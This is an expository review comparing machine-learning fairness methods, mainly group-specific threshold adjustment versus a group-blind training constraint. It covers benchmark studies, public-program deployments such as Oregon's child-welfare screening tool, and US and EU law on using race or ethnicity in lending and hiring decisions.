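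The adjustment also took little computing time. Exponentiated gradient, one of the two best training methods, took about ten times as long to fit as the gradient boosting model it was based on. Grid search took about as long or longer. FairGBM, another training method, added little time. The whole study used 20,526 hours of processor time.

This result replaces 2 to 5 percent as the best estimate of the adjustment's penalty relative to other methods, at least for large tabular data sets and where the decision maker is allowed to use group membership. The older studies used small data sets and mostly simple models, and they compared methods at different gap sizes.

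Some of the 11 settings were easy tests. On the income task with four groups, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38, so there was much to correct. With only two groups, the gap was 0.16. On the other four tasks with two groups, it was below 0.10, and on two of those it was below 0.01, where any method would look fair. The medical data set was much smaller than the others, and its margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate difference.

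### Fair training as a source of better scores

The advice that follows from the study is to adjust the most accurate model, which is not always an ordinary one. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method:

| Task | Source of the most accurate model |
|---|---|
| Income | Ordinary gradient boosting |
| Public health insurance coverage | Ordinary gradient boosting |
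| Commuting time | Gradient boosting after the correlation remover |
| Employment | Gradient boosting after the correlation remover |
| Change of address | Gradient boosting trained with grid search |

In these three tasks, the winning classifier combined a fairness method with a later adjustment. This resembles the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues, except that the first step here selects the model for its accuracy, regardless of its gap. The fairness methods may have helped for reasons unrelated to fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that one reason may be the extra computing these methods use, and they cite research indicating that fairness constraints can improve learning when labels contain errors. A developer with enough computing power should therefore include models trained with fairness methods among the candidates.

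Islam and colleagues were more pessimistic about combining methods, warning that it can reduce accuracy substantially, takes longer and requires access to every stage of the system. The loss of accuracy is a real danger if each stage enforces its own fairness condition. It is less of a concern in Cruz and Hardt's procedure, because unprocessing first removes the earlier condition's effect on the thresholds.

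### What the large study did not test

Cruz and Hardt tested only methods with usable open-source versions, and the training constraint of Zafar and colleagues was not among them, so the evidence about that method is indirect. Exponentiated gradient and grid search should be stronger competitors because they limit the error rates themselves instead of a covariance, but they did not beat the adjustment. The logistic regressions were also too inaccurate or too unequal to appear among the best models in the two tasks that Cruz and Hardt show in detail. A constrained logistic regression, which Zafar and colleagues trained in their experiments, would probably have had the same difficulty, but more because of the logistic regression than the constraint.

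The study also doesn't establish how well group-blind classifiers can do. The adjusted model needs to know each person's race to apply the right threshold. Cruz and Hardt list race among the features in the census data but do not state whether the rival models could use it when making decisions. If they could not, the adjusted model had information that its rivals lacked, which may explain some of its success.

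An employer or lender who may not use race cannot use the winning classifier. The older result from Islam and colleagues is still relevant to them because it included a group-blind classifier trained with Zafar and colleagues' constraint. It shows that the constraint can narrow the gaps on real data without giving the classifier the protected attribute as an input. But it relied on three small data sets, two of which have serious flaws, so it is weak evidence about how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

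All these studies used tables with one row per person and at most a few dozen columns. Gradient boosting predicts well from such data, and Cruz and Hardt think its scores are probably close to the true probabilities. That would explain their result, because Hardt and colleagues proved that the adjustment is nearly optimal under that condition. It would also explain why the counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues never appeared among 11,000 models.

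Cruz and Hardt did not examine images or text, so their result may not hold for them. A model that identifies a disease from a scan might give scores that are far from the true probabilities, and adjusting those scores could waste information that a fair training method would use. They raise a similar doubt about small data sets, where even the best model may be further from the ideal. A developer in either situation can repeat their test by unprocessing the candidate models, adjusting the best one to the same gap as its rivals, and comparing their accuracy on new cases.

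### Private synthetic data

Companies and public bodies that cannot share personal records increasingly publish artificial ones with similar statistical properties. *Where to Intervene?*, a benchmark by Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), tested whether fairness methods still work on a model trained with such records, a condition the earlier studies had not considered.

Artificial records can still reveal information about real people, so the generators in this study satisfied differential privacy. This is a guarantee about how much one person's record can affect the result. If D and D′ are two data sets that differ in a single person's record, and M is the program that generates the artificial data, then for every set S of possible results

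P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise. Noise tends to hide patterns in small groups first, and earlier research had found that private training can reduce accuracy most for minorities.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi used the Adult and COMPAS data sets, census records from Utah and an artificial population with built-in bias. They trained three kinds of classifier on the original data and on private synthetic data, each with and without a fairness method, and varied the privacy parameter ε. A fairness method that uses only the synthetic data cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

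The fairness methods undid part of the damage that the noise had caused. Three were the most reliable:

- the adjustment of Hardt and colleagues
- reject option classification, another adjustment, which changes decisions about people close to the threshold
- reweighing, which gives some training cases more weight than others

The two adjustments generally offered the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. Often, few or no other classifiers were both fairer and more accurate. Reweighing reduced the gaps steadily but usually lowered accuracy more.

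Training methods, especially exponentiated gradient, kept accuracy close to that of a model without any fairness method, but they closed less of the gap. Someone who looked only at accuracy would again have preferred them, which is the mistake Cruz and Hardt had warned about.

The benchmark supports the 2023 result even for models trained on deliberately distorted data, whose scores nobody could expect to be close to the true probabilities. It also agrees with Islam and colleagues' finding that adjusted classifiers are less affected by errors in the training data. This is probably because the adjustment sets only a few numbers, and noise disturbs the totals behind them less than it disturbs the many patterns a model has to learn. The totals for a very small group would be less stable, so the adjustment could lose this advantage there.

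## Tests on real decision problems

Benchmark tests don't limit how many positive predictions a classifier can make. A public agency usually has the staff or money for only a fixed number of cases, k, so it ranks everyone by score and acts on the k highest. The advantage of adjustment after training is even clearer in tests under this rule than in the benchmarks, partly because Zafar and colleagues designed their constraint for a different kind of decision.

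### Four public-policy problems

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compares fairness methods on four problems. Three came from the researchers' government partners, whose records are confidential. The fourth uses public data from DonorsChoose, a charity website where teachers ask for donations to classroom projects. DonorsChoose was not a partner, so the researchers invented a plausible program for it.

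| Setting | Cases in the data | Predicted event | Share with the event | Places (k) | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 61,192 people | Return to jail within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 4,593 properties | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| School support, El Salvador | 801,242 students | Dropping out | 25% | 10,000 | Students too old for their grade, and others |
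| Help for DonorsChoose projects | 210,310 projects | No full funding within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

Selection brings help in all four settings, so the harmful error is missing a case that needs it. The team therefore equalized the TPR, which is equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues intended it. They measured performance by precision, the share of selected cases in which the predicted event occurred. When k is fixed, precision on a given data set also determines the overall TPR and accuracy.

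They compared the groups' TPRs as a ratio because a small program misses nearly everyone in need. If it reaches 2 percent of the people in need in one group and 1 percent in another, the FNRs are 98 and 99 percent. The gap is only one percentage point, although people in need are twice as likely to get help in the first group.

Without any fairness method, true positive rates were 30 to 100 percent higher for one group than for the other. Zafar et al.'s training constraint narrowed this disparity only slightly in three settings and widened it in El Salvador, even though the team set the permitted gap in false negative rates to almost zero. Group-specific thresholds removed the disparity in most cases, with a negligible loss of precision in all four settings.

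Simpler remedies were unreliable. Leaving out the sensitive attribute improved fairness somewhat in El Salvador and on DonorsChoose, had no effect in San Jose, and made the Johnson County models slightly less fair. Choosing a fairer model from those already trained could remove the disparity on DonorsChoose, but precision fell by nearly half. Group-specific thresholds also worked when combined with the other methods, though the combinations were no more precise than thresholds alone.

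### Why the training constraint fits badly

The constraint compares errors on the two sides of the classifier's own boundary, which in logistic regression is a predicted probability of 50 percent. An agency with k places instead sets its cutoff at the score of the k-th ranked person, and equal error rates at the classifier's boundary don't imply equal error rates at that cutoff.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups will return to jail, and a constrained classifier flags 60 of them in each group. The FNR is 40 percent in both groups, so the classifier satisfies its constraint. But the county can help only 50 people, and it chooses those with the highest scores. They are 36 people from group 0, of whom 30 will return, and 14 from group 1, of whom 10 will return. The program's TPR is 30 percent for group 0 and 10 percent for group 1.

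Lamba and colleagues say that the constraint may work well without a capacity limit and that their result is not a criticism of the constraint itself. A version for top-k decisions would be hard to build because the settings that select exactly k people can form separate regions. To get from one region to another, a training method that moves in small steps has to pass through settings that select too many or too few people. Lamba and colleagues knew of no training method that improves fairness under a capacity limit.

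The comparison also mixes kinds of model, because the unconstrained candidates included random forests and boosted trees, which cannot be trained with the constraint. This may affect the differences in precision, but the mismatch between the two lines would remain with any model.

### Thresholds for a fixed number of places

Group-specific thresholds are easier to adapt, because the agency can set them at the line it will actually use. The procedure needs a past cohort whose outcomes are known:

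1. Rank the members of each group by score.
2. Going down each list, calculate the share of the group's people in need reached so far.
3. Merge the lists in order of that share and take the first k people.
4. Count how many of them come from each group, and give each group that many places in the next cohort.

In the example, the top 22 people in group 0 and the top 28 in group 1 might each include 19 who will return to jail. Each group's TPR would then be 19 percent, and precision would fall from 80 to 76 percent. The following year, the county would help the 22 people with the highest scores in group 0 and the 28 with the highest in group 1.

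The agency carries over the numbers of places rather than the thresholds because scores drift from year to year. A cutoff that selected 50 people last year might select 70 this year. The method randomizes only to break ties, but the agency must know everyone's group and be legally free to use that information.

Some organizations rank people without a fixed k. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026) compares groups without a threshold, on the grounds that hospitals use risk scores to decide who gets attention first. One of its measures compares the probability that a random positive case from group A outranks a random negative case from group B with the probability that a random positive case from B outranks a random negative case from A.

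### The cost in precision

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the change in precision in the same four settings. They used one cohort to choose the numbers of places and tested them on the next, as an agency would have to. In a first experiment on one Johnson County cohort, they adjusted a large set of models, and precision changed by an average of −0.0006, less than one person in 500. Across the four settings, the average difference was never more than one percentage point.

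They also report that none of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. A test with only a few cohorts per setting could easily miss a real difference, so the small size of the observed differences is better evidence than the p-values.

The adjustment lowers precision only slightly because it swaps people near the cutoff, where the candidates are much alike. If a program with 500 places replaces 50 people with 50 others whose chance of being in need is five percentage points lower, it reaches two or three fewer people in need, and precision falls by half a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss would be larger for a program with many more places, or where the model is much less accurate for one group. They equalized only the TPR, so their result does not show that equalized odds would lower precision as little.

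In an earlier project, described in *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which wanted to prepare social-service plans for 150 people likely to face a new misdemeanor case. Of the 150 highest-risk people, 109 had a new case or jail booking within six months, but Hispanic people were underrepresented. Equalizing the TPRs lowered precision slightly, from 72.7 to 70.7 percent, meaning that three fewer of the 150 people selected had a new case or booking.

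It also left fewer places for Black people than the unadjusted list did. The office would have needed 218 places to raise every group to the highest group's TPR instead. Even that TPR was only 0.81 percent, so equal opportunity in a program this small means that each group has the same very low chance of help.

#### Small groups and later cohorts

Benchmarks usually split one pool of records at random, so they can't show whether an adjustment still works when the population changes. In Johnson County, the unadjusted models had true positive rates 40 to 100 percent higher for white than for Black people in successive cohorts, and the adjustment kept the ratio of the two rates close to one in later cohorts. The results for Hispanic people, about 11 percent of each cohort, were similar but varied more.

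Rodolfa and colleagues tried a more elaborate method, choosing the best model for each group separately before setting the numbers of places, but it did worse for the small Hispanic group. A model can look good on a few people by luck, and the method then gives their group too few places. When the team resampled the data to vary the Hispanic share from 5 to 38 percent, separate models did as well as a single adjusted model only when that share was above 20 percent.

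These tests use historical records, so they don't show whether staff follow the list or whether the help works equally well for each group. San Jose ran a four-month field trial in 2017, but it confirmed only that the model predicted accurately, not that it was fair.

### Eight evaluations in 2026

A broader study, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), applied Fairlearn's version of the adjustment to eight prediction tasks, using public data and no capacity limit. The adjustment did not always help. The table shows the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-treated groups before and after adjustment for equalized odds.

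| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism (COMPAS) | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Income | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Bar exam | 0.543 → 0.060 | – | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Bar exam, prepared differently | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
| Consumer loans | 0.038 → 0.047 | – | 0.053 → 0.049 |
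| Farm loans | 0.005 → 0.047 | – | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Use of medical care | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| Student performance | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

The gap narrowed in 15 of the 21 cases and widened in six. It narrowed in 12 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2, but in only three of the seven that started below 0.1. Narla's own headline figures, which are for demographic parity, show a similar pattern. They show improvement in nine of 14 cases with a large initial gap and harm in three of four with a very small one. Both sets of figures support the advice to measure the gap before correcting it.

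Much of the apparent harm arises because Narla chose the thresholds on the same records that had trained the models. A random forest nearly memorizes those records, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. In the demographic parity version, this design raised the random forest's gap on student performance from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records, the gap instead fell from 0.235 to 0.007.

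Very small groups distorted other results. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and excluding them reduces the gap for gradient boosting from 1.000 to 0.296. An agency that monitored such a gap would mostly be tracking results for a few people.

The adjustment also maximized balanced accuracy, which weights the TPR and one minus the FPR equally, while the unadjusted models used the default threshold. In the farm loan data, the demographic parity version raised the share of predicted defaults from about 2 percent to between 16 and 19 percent, although only 5 percent of borrowers defaulted. When a model rarely predicts default, its error rates cannot differ much between groups, so some of the widening probably came from maximizing balanced accuracy rather than from the fairness condition.

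The study is a useful warning about careless use, but a weak estimate of how often the adjustment does harm. Two of its eight tasks use the same bar exam data, and another has only 395 students. The study also used only one random seed, so it can't show how much the results would vary. Narla also tested a monitor meant to detect when fairness worsens after launch, but only on a simulated shift.

### A deployment in Oregon

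The best-documented deployment is in child welfare. Oregon's Department of Human Services (Oregon DHS) built a tool for the hotline workers who decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse. It gives each child a score from 1 to 4 for the risk of removal from home within two years, and another for the risk of a future investigation. The agency chose equalized odds as its fairness criterion and sought to meet it by setting separate thresholds for each group, without randomization.

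Before-and-after figures exist for the correction, but both sets come from historical reports. For the removal score, they were these:

| Group | FNR before | FNR after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 36% | 29% | 15% | 21% |
| Hispanic | 29% | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| Native American | 24% | 30% | 34% | 27% |
| White (apparently with Asian) | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| All children | 33% | 29% | 17% | 21% |

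The agency summarized fairness by the smallest ratio between any two groups' FPRs or FNRs, where 1 means equality. This ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy fell from 81 to 79 percent. False high-risk scores became less likely for Native American children but more likely for children in every other group. Since only 7 percent of the 144,166 children were later removed from home, the higher overall FPR means several thousand more false high-risk scores.

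Eleven screeners began using the tool in December 2018, and about 90 percent of all screeners had access by July 2019. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* lists the results the agency hoped for by the end of that year, including less disproportionate removal of children of color. It gives no error rates measured after launch. It also warns that the effect of any one change would be hard to isolate, because the state had merged its hotlines and hired about 70 percent of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare.

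The agency developed a second tool to predict whether a child's return to their family would last. Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe how they chose its thresholds, by minimizing

(1 − w) · (1 − B) + w · Δ

where B is the same smallest ratio, Δ is the share of children whose score changes, and w sets how much the agency minds such changes. Changing fewer than 5 percent of the scores raised B from 0.59 to 0.87 at the high-risk threshold. Purdy and Glass warn that this may be optimistic because they didn't test the thresholds on separate data. They rejected the random decisions of Hardt and colleagues because the agency's stakeholders would not accept a child's score depending on chance.

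*Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) describes how New York City's public hospitals checked two models in their medical records system for bias. There seems to be no comparable record of a public body or company using Zafar and colleagues' training constraint.

Oregon stopped using the hotline tool at the end of June 2022. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the agency told its staff the change would reduce disparities in who gets investigated. A spokesman would not say which disparities had influenced the decision. The agency had already paused its pilot of the second tool because of inadequate data. Without error rates from the years the tool was in use, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the correction stopped working on new reports or the disparities arose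 in the screeners' own decisions.

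## Using group membership when the decision is made

Separate thresholds did best in the large benchmark study and in the tests on public programs, but they work only if the decision maker knows every new person's group and may legally act on it. Zafar and colleagues' training constraint requires group membership only for past cases. In American lending and hiring, this difference often determines which method a company can use.

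### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B, which it amended in April 2026. The official commentary in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistical credit-scoring system to use age as a variable if it doesn't count old age against an applicant, but prohibits it from using any of the other protected characteristics.

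If blue and green stood for two races, the lender with thresholds of 3 and 2 would almost certainly break this law, because it would reject a blue applicant with a score of 2 but lend to a green applicant with the same score. A good motive is not generally a defense. Regulation B used to provide a partial exception by letting for-profit lenders reserve special credit programs for groups that their ordinary standards would probably turn away. The amended version no longer lets these lenders use race, color, national origin or sex to define such groups.

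Group-blind training is easier to defend because the finished model contains no protected characteristic. But the amended commentary also prohibits neutral-looking criteria that function as proxies for a protected characteristic, if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic. A lender could argue that its features are ordinary credit variables and that the constraint only affected their weights. An opponent could answer that the lender chose those weights to change the results for one race. The regulation does not mention training constraints, so the courts would have to decide.

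### Hiring and *Ricci v. DeStefano*

Employment law is more explicit. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end race-norming, the practice of ranking applicants only against others of their own race. The ban covers the separate cutoffs that Cole proposed in the 1970s, and its wording fits the adjustment in Hardt et al. almost exactly. A lawyer might argue that a model that reads résumés is not a "test", but the general prohibition on disparate treatment would still apply to separate cutoffs.

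The leading case on changing results afterwards is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters a promotion exam and then discarded the results, because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who had done well, since it had no strong evidence that it would have lost the lawsuit. The majority cited the 1991 ban on rescoring tests by race and reasoned that an employer also may not discard a test's results for racial reasons. It added that an employer may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

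Zafar and colleagues cite the case to argue against demographic parity. They say courts have found reverse discrimination against qualified candidates unlawful, and that equal error rates avoid such discrimination. But the ruling depended on the city's reason for discarding the results, not on any particular measure of fairness. An employer who changed exam results because false negative rates differed by race would have much the same problem as New Haven.

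The remark about designing a test in advance supports their method more. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, criticize group-blind training on other grounds but agree that it fits this part of the ruling, because the employer settles the rule before anyone applies. But Justice Scalia, in a separate opinion that the CFPB quotes, objected to employers evaluating the racial outcomes of their policies and making decisions because of those outcomes. On that view, choosing a model for its racial results is a racial decision even if race is never an input to the model.

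Public agencies must also respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, under which courts accept explicit racial classifications only if they have a compelling reason and are narrowly tailored. Oregon's race-specific thresholds for child-welfare scores would have faced this test if challenged in court.

### Disparate impact since April 2025

The main legal reason to constrain a model has been disparate-impact liability. Under this doctrine, a plaintiff can challenge a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended the disparity. The practice is lawful if it meets a legitimate need that a less harmful alternative could not meet as well. Training with a fairness constraint is one way to search for such an alternative. But disparate impact is usually measured by comparing outcomes such as approval rates, so a plaintiff could still challenge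 a model with equal error rates when base rates differ.

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order changes what federal agencies enforce, but it can't repeal a statute, so employers can still face such claims under federal employment law, as can landlords and mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB went further and removed disparate impact from Regulation B, arguing that the text of ECOA refers to discrimination but not to the effects of a lender's policies. It was also concerned that the doctrine pushes lenders to take race into account and makes AI models more burdensome to develop. Many objectors replied that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. They also cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts were free to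 look at effects.

The change took effect on July 21, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Two federal appeals courts had found, with little discussion, that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and two others had assumed it without deciding. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community developers asked a federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

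Some states are moving in the opposite direction. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey had already adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it. The association argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled when Romero's report appeared.

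Group-blind training can narrow disparities without using race in any decision. Whether this avoids the conflict depends on whether choosing a rule with racial results in mind already counts as discrimination, the question that divided the justices in *Ricci*.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

European law restricts the use of data on group membership as well as the decision itself. Organizations may process special categories of personal data only on narrow grounds. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, use special-category data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias.

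The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has widened this permission in a new Article 4a. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, but the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that providers of high-risk systems may use the data only when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. They must secure the data, limit its re-use and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

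The permission now extends to organizations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary published before the final text, this extension covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article on the legal site Mondaq, reports that European data protection authorities insisted that the changes must not weaken fundamental rights, and that the negotiators then restored the requirement of strict necessity.

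These conditions suit training much better than separate thresholds. A developer can use ethnic origin to train and check a constrained model and then delete the data. Separate thresholds require the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as the system runs. That is hard to reconcile with a permission meant for exceptional cases and a duty to delete, although a lawyer could argue that each use of a threshold corrects bias. The permission covers only the processing of data, and EU equality law still applies to the decision. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ended insurance premiums that differ by sex, even though sex helps to predict claims.

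### Unequal treatment through correlated features

Group-blind training formally avoids disparate treatment, but Lipton and colleagues argue that it can do so in form only. Suppose the other features x completely reveal the group z, so that z = g(x) for some function g. Then any rule f(x, z) that uses the group has an exact copy, f(x, g(x)), that makes the same decisions without taking z as an input. If only green applicants had accounts at a certain bank, a flexible model could apply a threshold of 2 to that bank's customers and 3 to everyone else. Lipton and colleagues think the copy should face as much legal suspicion as the original.

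Usually the other features only partly reveal a person's group. Training then favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whichever group they belong to. To show this, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates, half of them women. Past employers had based their decisions only on experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. A candidate with about 10 years had an even chance of being hired, and one with 12 was almost certain to be hired. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected the decisions.

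They then trained a classifier with Zafar and colleagues' earlier method, which aims for equal selection rates. The classifier raised the women's hiring rate to 105 percent of the men's by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some men with too little experience because theirs was long.

Because nobody would knowingly include hair length in a hiring model, the second test used data from about 9,000 real applicants to a master's program in computer science. Faculty had judged men and women acceptable at almost the same rate, and Lipton and colleagues introduced bias by relabeling a quarter of the accepted women as rejected. The remaining features, such as country and field of interest, were weak predictors of gender. A model trained to predict gender from these features ranked a random woman as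 more likely to be female than a random man only 59 percent of the time.

The trained classifier still used these hints. Of the 43 applicants who lost their places because of the constraint, five were women, all of whom had features more typical of male applicants. The constraint raised the women's admission rate from 71.4 to 77.6 percent of the men's and could not raise it further. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3 percent at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100 percent with a further accuracy loss of less than one percent.

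Results were similar on five public data sets. The table shows the disadvantaged group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100 means parity. Lipton and colleagues set the separate thresholds to match the constrained model's accuracy.

| Prediction | Groups | No constraint | Training constraint | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 31 | 29 | 53 |
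| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit default | Sex | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49 | 84 | 100 |

Some of the shortfall arises because the constraint limits a covariance instead of the selection rates. The credit result also overstates the advantage of the thresholds, because the constraint had lowered accuracy there from 82 to 74 percent, so the thresholds could give up a lot of accuracy. But a better training method could not, in principle, reverse the comparison. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for any given pair of selection rates, separate thresholds on the true probabilities are at least as accurate as any group-blind rule.

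*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an argument about incentives, based on the admissions case. It points out that the constraint favors applicants in subfields that have attracted more women, such as human–computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A woman who chooses machine learning is then treated worse than before, so the policy could deepen the divide it is meant to reduce.

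### From selection rates to error rates

Lipton and colleagues note that their results don't directly apply to equality of opportunity. In the hair example, a constraint on error rates would have much less to correct than one on selection rates. By a rough calculation from their formulas, a cutoff just above ten years of experience selects 14 percent of women and 52 percent of men, a gap of 38 points. Among candidates whom past employers would have hired, the same cutoff wrongly rejects 13 percent of women and 6 percent of men, a gap of seven points. Lowering the cutoff by one year for everyone would shrink that gap to about one point without using hair. But it would widen the FPR gap from about one point to eight, so training for equalized odds would still favor using hair.

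The underlying mechanism does apply to error rates. The copying argument works for any fairness criterion, and the best group-blind rule for equal opportunity, which Zhang and colleagues derived, weighs people by the group their features suggest. With the earlier weights of 1.4 for green repayers and 0.9 for blue ones, consider a green applicant who looks blue. Given the applicant's features, there is a 2 percent chance of a green repayer, a 50 percent chance of a blue repayer and a 48 percent chance of a defaulter. A lender without a fairness rule would approve the loan, since repayment is more likely than default. Under the fair rule, the weighted chance of repayment is 1.4 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.478, just below the 0.48 chance of default, so the lender refuses. The rule is meant to help green applicants, but it denies this one a loan that a lower threshold for the green group would have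 allowed.

The point about accuracy also applies to equal FPRs, since separate thresholds on the true probabilities are the most accurate way to achieve them. Lipton and colleagues tested only equal selection rates, so it remains unknown how many people an error-rate constraint would harm in practice.

Defenders of group-blind training can reasonably reply that an unconstrained model also uses features that correlate with group membership, and that a constraint sometimes reduces their influence. In the second artificial population of Zafar and colleagues, the fair classifier equalized the error rates by ignoring the feature that favored one group. Developers can also leave out features with no bearing on the outcome, although the admissions test shows that ordinary features also carry information about group membership. Where the law forbids separate thresholds, their better results are irrelevant,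 because the only choice is between a group-blind model with a constraint and one without.

Lipton and colleagues refute the idea that a group-blind classifier treats people without regard to their group, but they don't show that such a classifier is unlawful. They distinguish the technical condition from the legal concept. The legal risk comes from the developer's intentions. Lipton and colleagues point out that the method gives developers an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. A lender who did this deliberately would be creating the kind of proxy that Regulation B prohibits.

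### Missing and wrong group records

Training a classifier to meet a fairness criterion requires the groups of past applicants, even if the classifier doesn't use group membership when it makes decisions, and many lenders don't have this data. Mortgage lenders have to ask about race and sex, but Regulation B generally prohibits other lenders from asking. A common substitute is to estimate race from surnames and addresses. During the 2026 rulemaking, some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still use such estimates to check their own compliance, but the CFPB declined to add anything to the regulation.

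Wrong records weaken the adjustment of Hardt and colleagues, but they don't necessarily ruin it. In the earlier example, the FPRs were 10 and 30 percent and the TPRs 80 and 70 percent. Suppose the set-up data put some people in the wrong group at random, while the decision maker later knows everyone's true group. Solving the linear program gives these results:

| Wrong records in the set-up data | Remaining FPR gap | Remaining TPR gap | Accuracy |
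|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 20% | 6.9 points | 3.4 points | 72.6% |
| 40% | 15.2 points | 7.6 points | 75.7% |
| 50% | 20 points | 10 points | 77.5% |

Errors in the group records make the groups look more alike than they are, so the adjustment corrects too little and loses less accuracy. Awasthi and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for balanced populations like this one. In their experiments with other populations, the classifier based on wrong records also usually made no more mistakes than the one based on correct records.

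However, their guarantee that the gaps never widen can fail if slightly too many records are wrong, or if the mistakes are moderately linked to the model's predictions. They consider it plausible that there is no such link when a lender guesses race from surnames and predicts creditworthiness from income. Guesses based on addresses are riskier, because neighborhoods also differ in income.

The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes about an applicant's group at the time of the decision. If the lender in the example had the wrong group for a random 20 percent of new applicants as well, the gaps would be 11 and 5.5 points. An audit based on the same records would find no gap, because the method equalizes the rates across the recorded groups.

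A group-blind classifier avoids the problem that random errors in the group records cause for the adjustment. If 20 percent of the records are wrong at random, true FPRs of 10 and 30 percent appear as 14 and 26 percent, and the recorded rates can be equal only if the true ones are. The covariance used by Zafar et al. also shrinks to 60 percent of its true size, so a measured covariance of zero still means that the true covariance is zero. However, a limit above zero would allow a larger true covariance than the developer intended, and the estimates need more data.

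### Private group data

People may not want a bank to know their ethnic origin or religion even where the law allows the question. One solution is randomized response, in which each person reports their true group with a known probability, say 80 percent, and the other group otherwise. This satisfies differential privacy with ε ≈ 1.4. No single answer is reliable, but an analyst can recover the rates for each group. In the example, where the groups are equally large, the recorded FPRs of 14 and 26 percent give

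(0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 26) / 0.6 = 10 percent

(0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 14) / 0.6 = 30 percent

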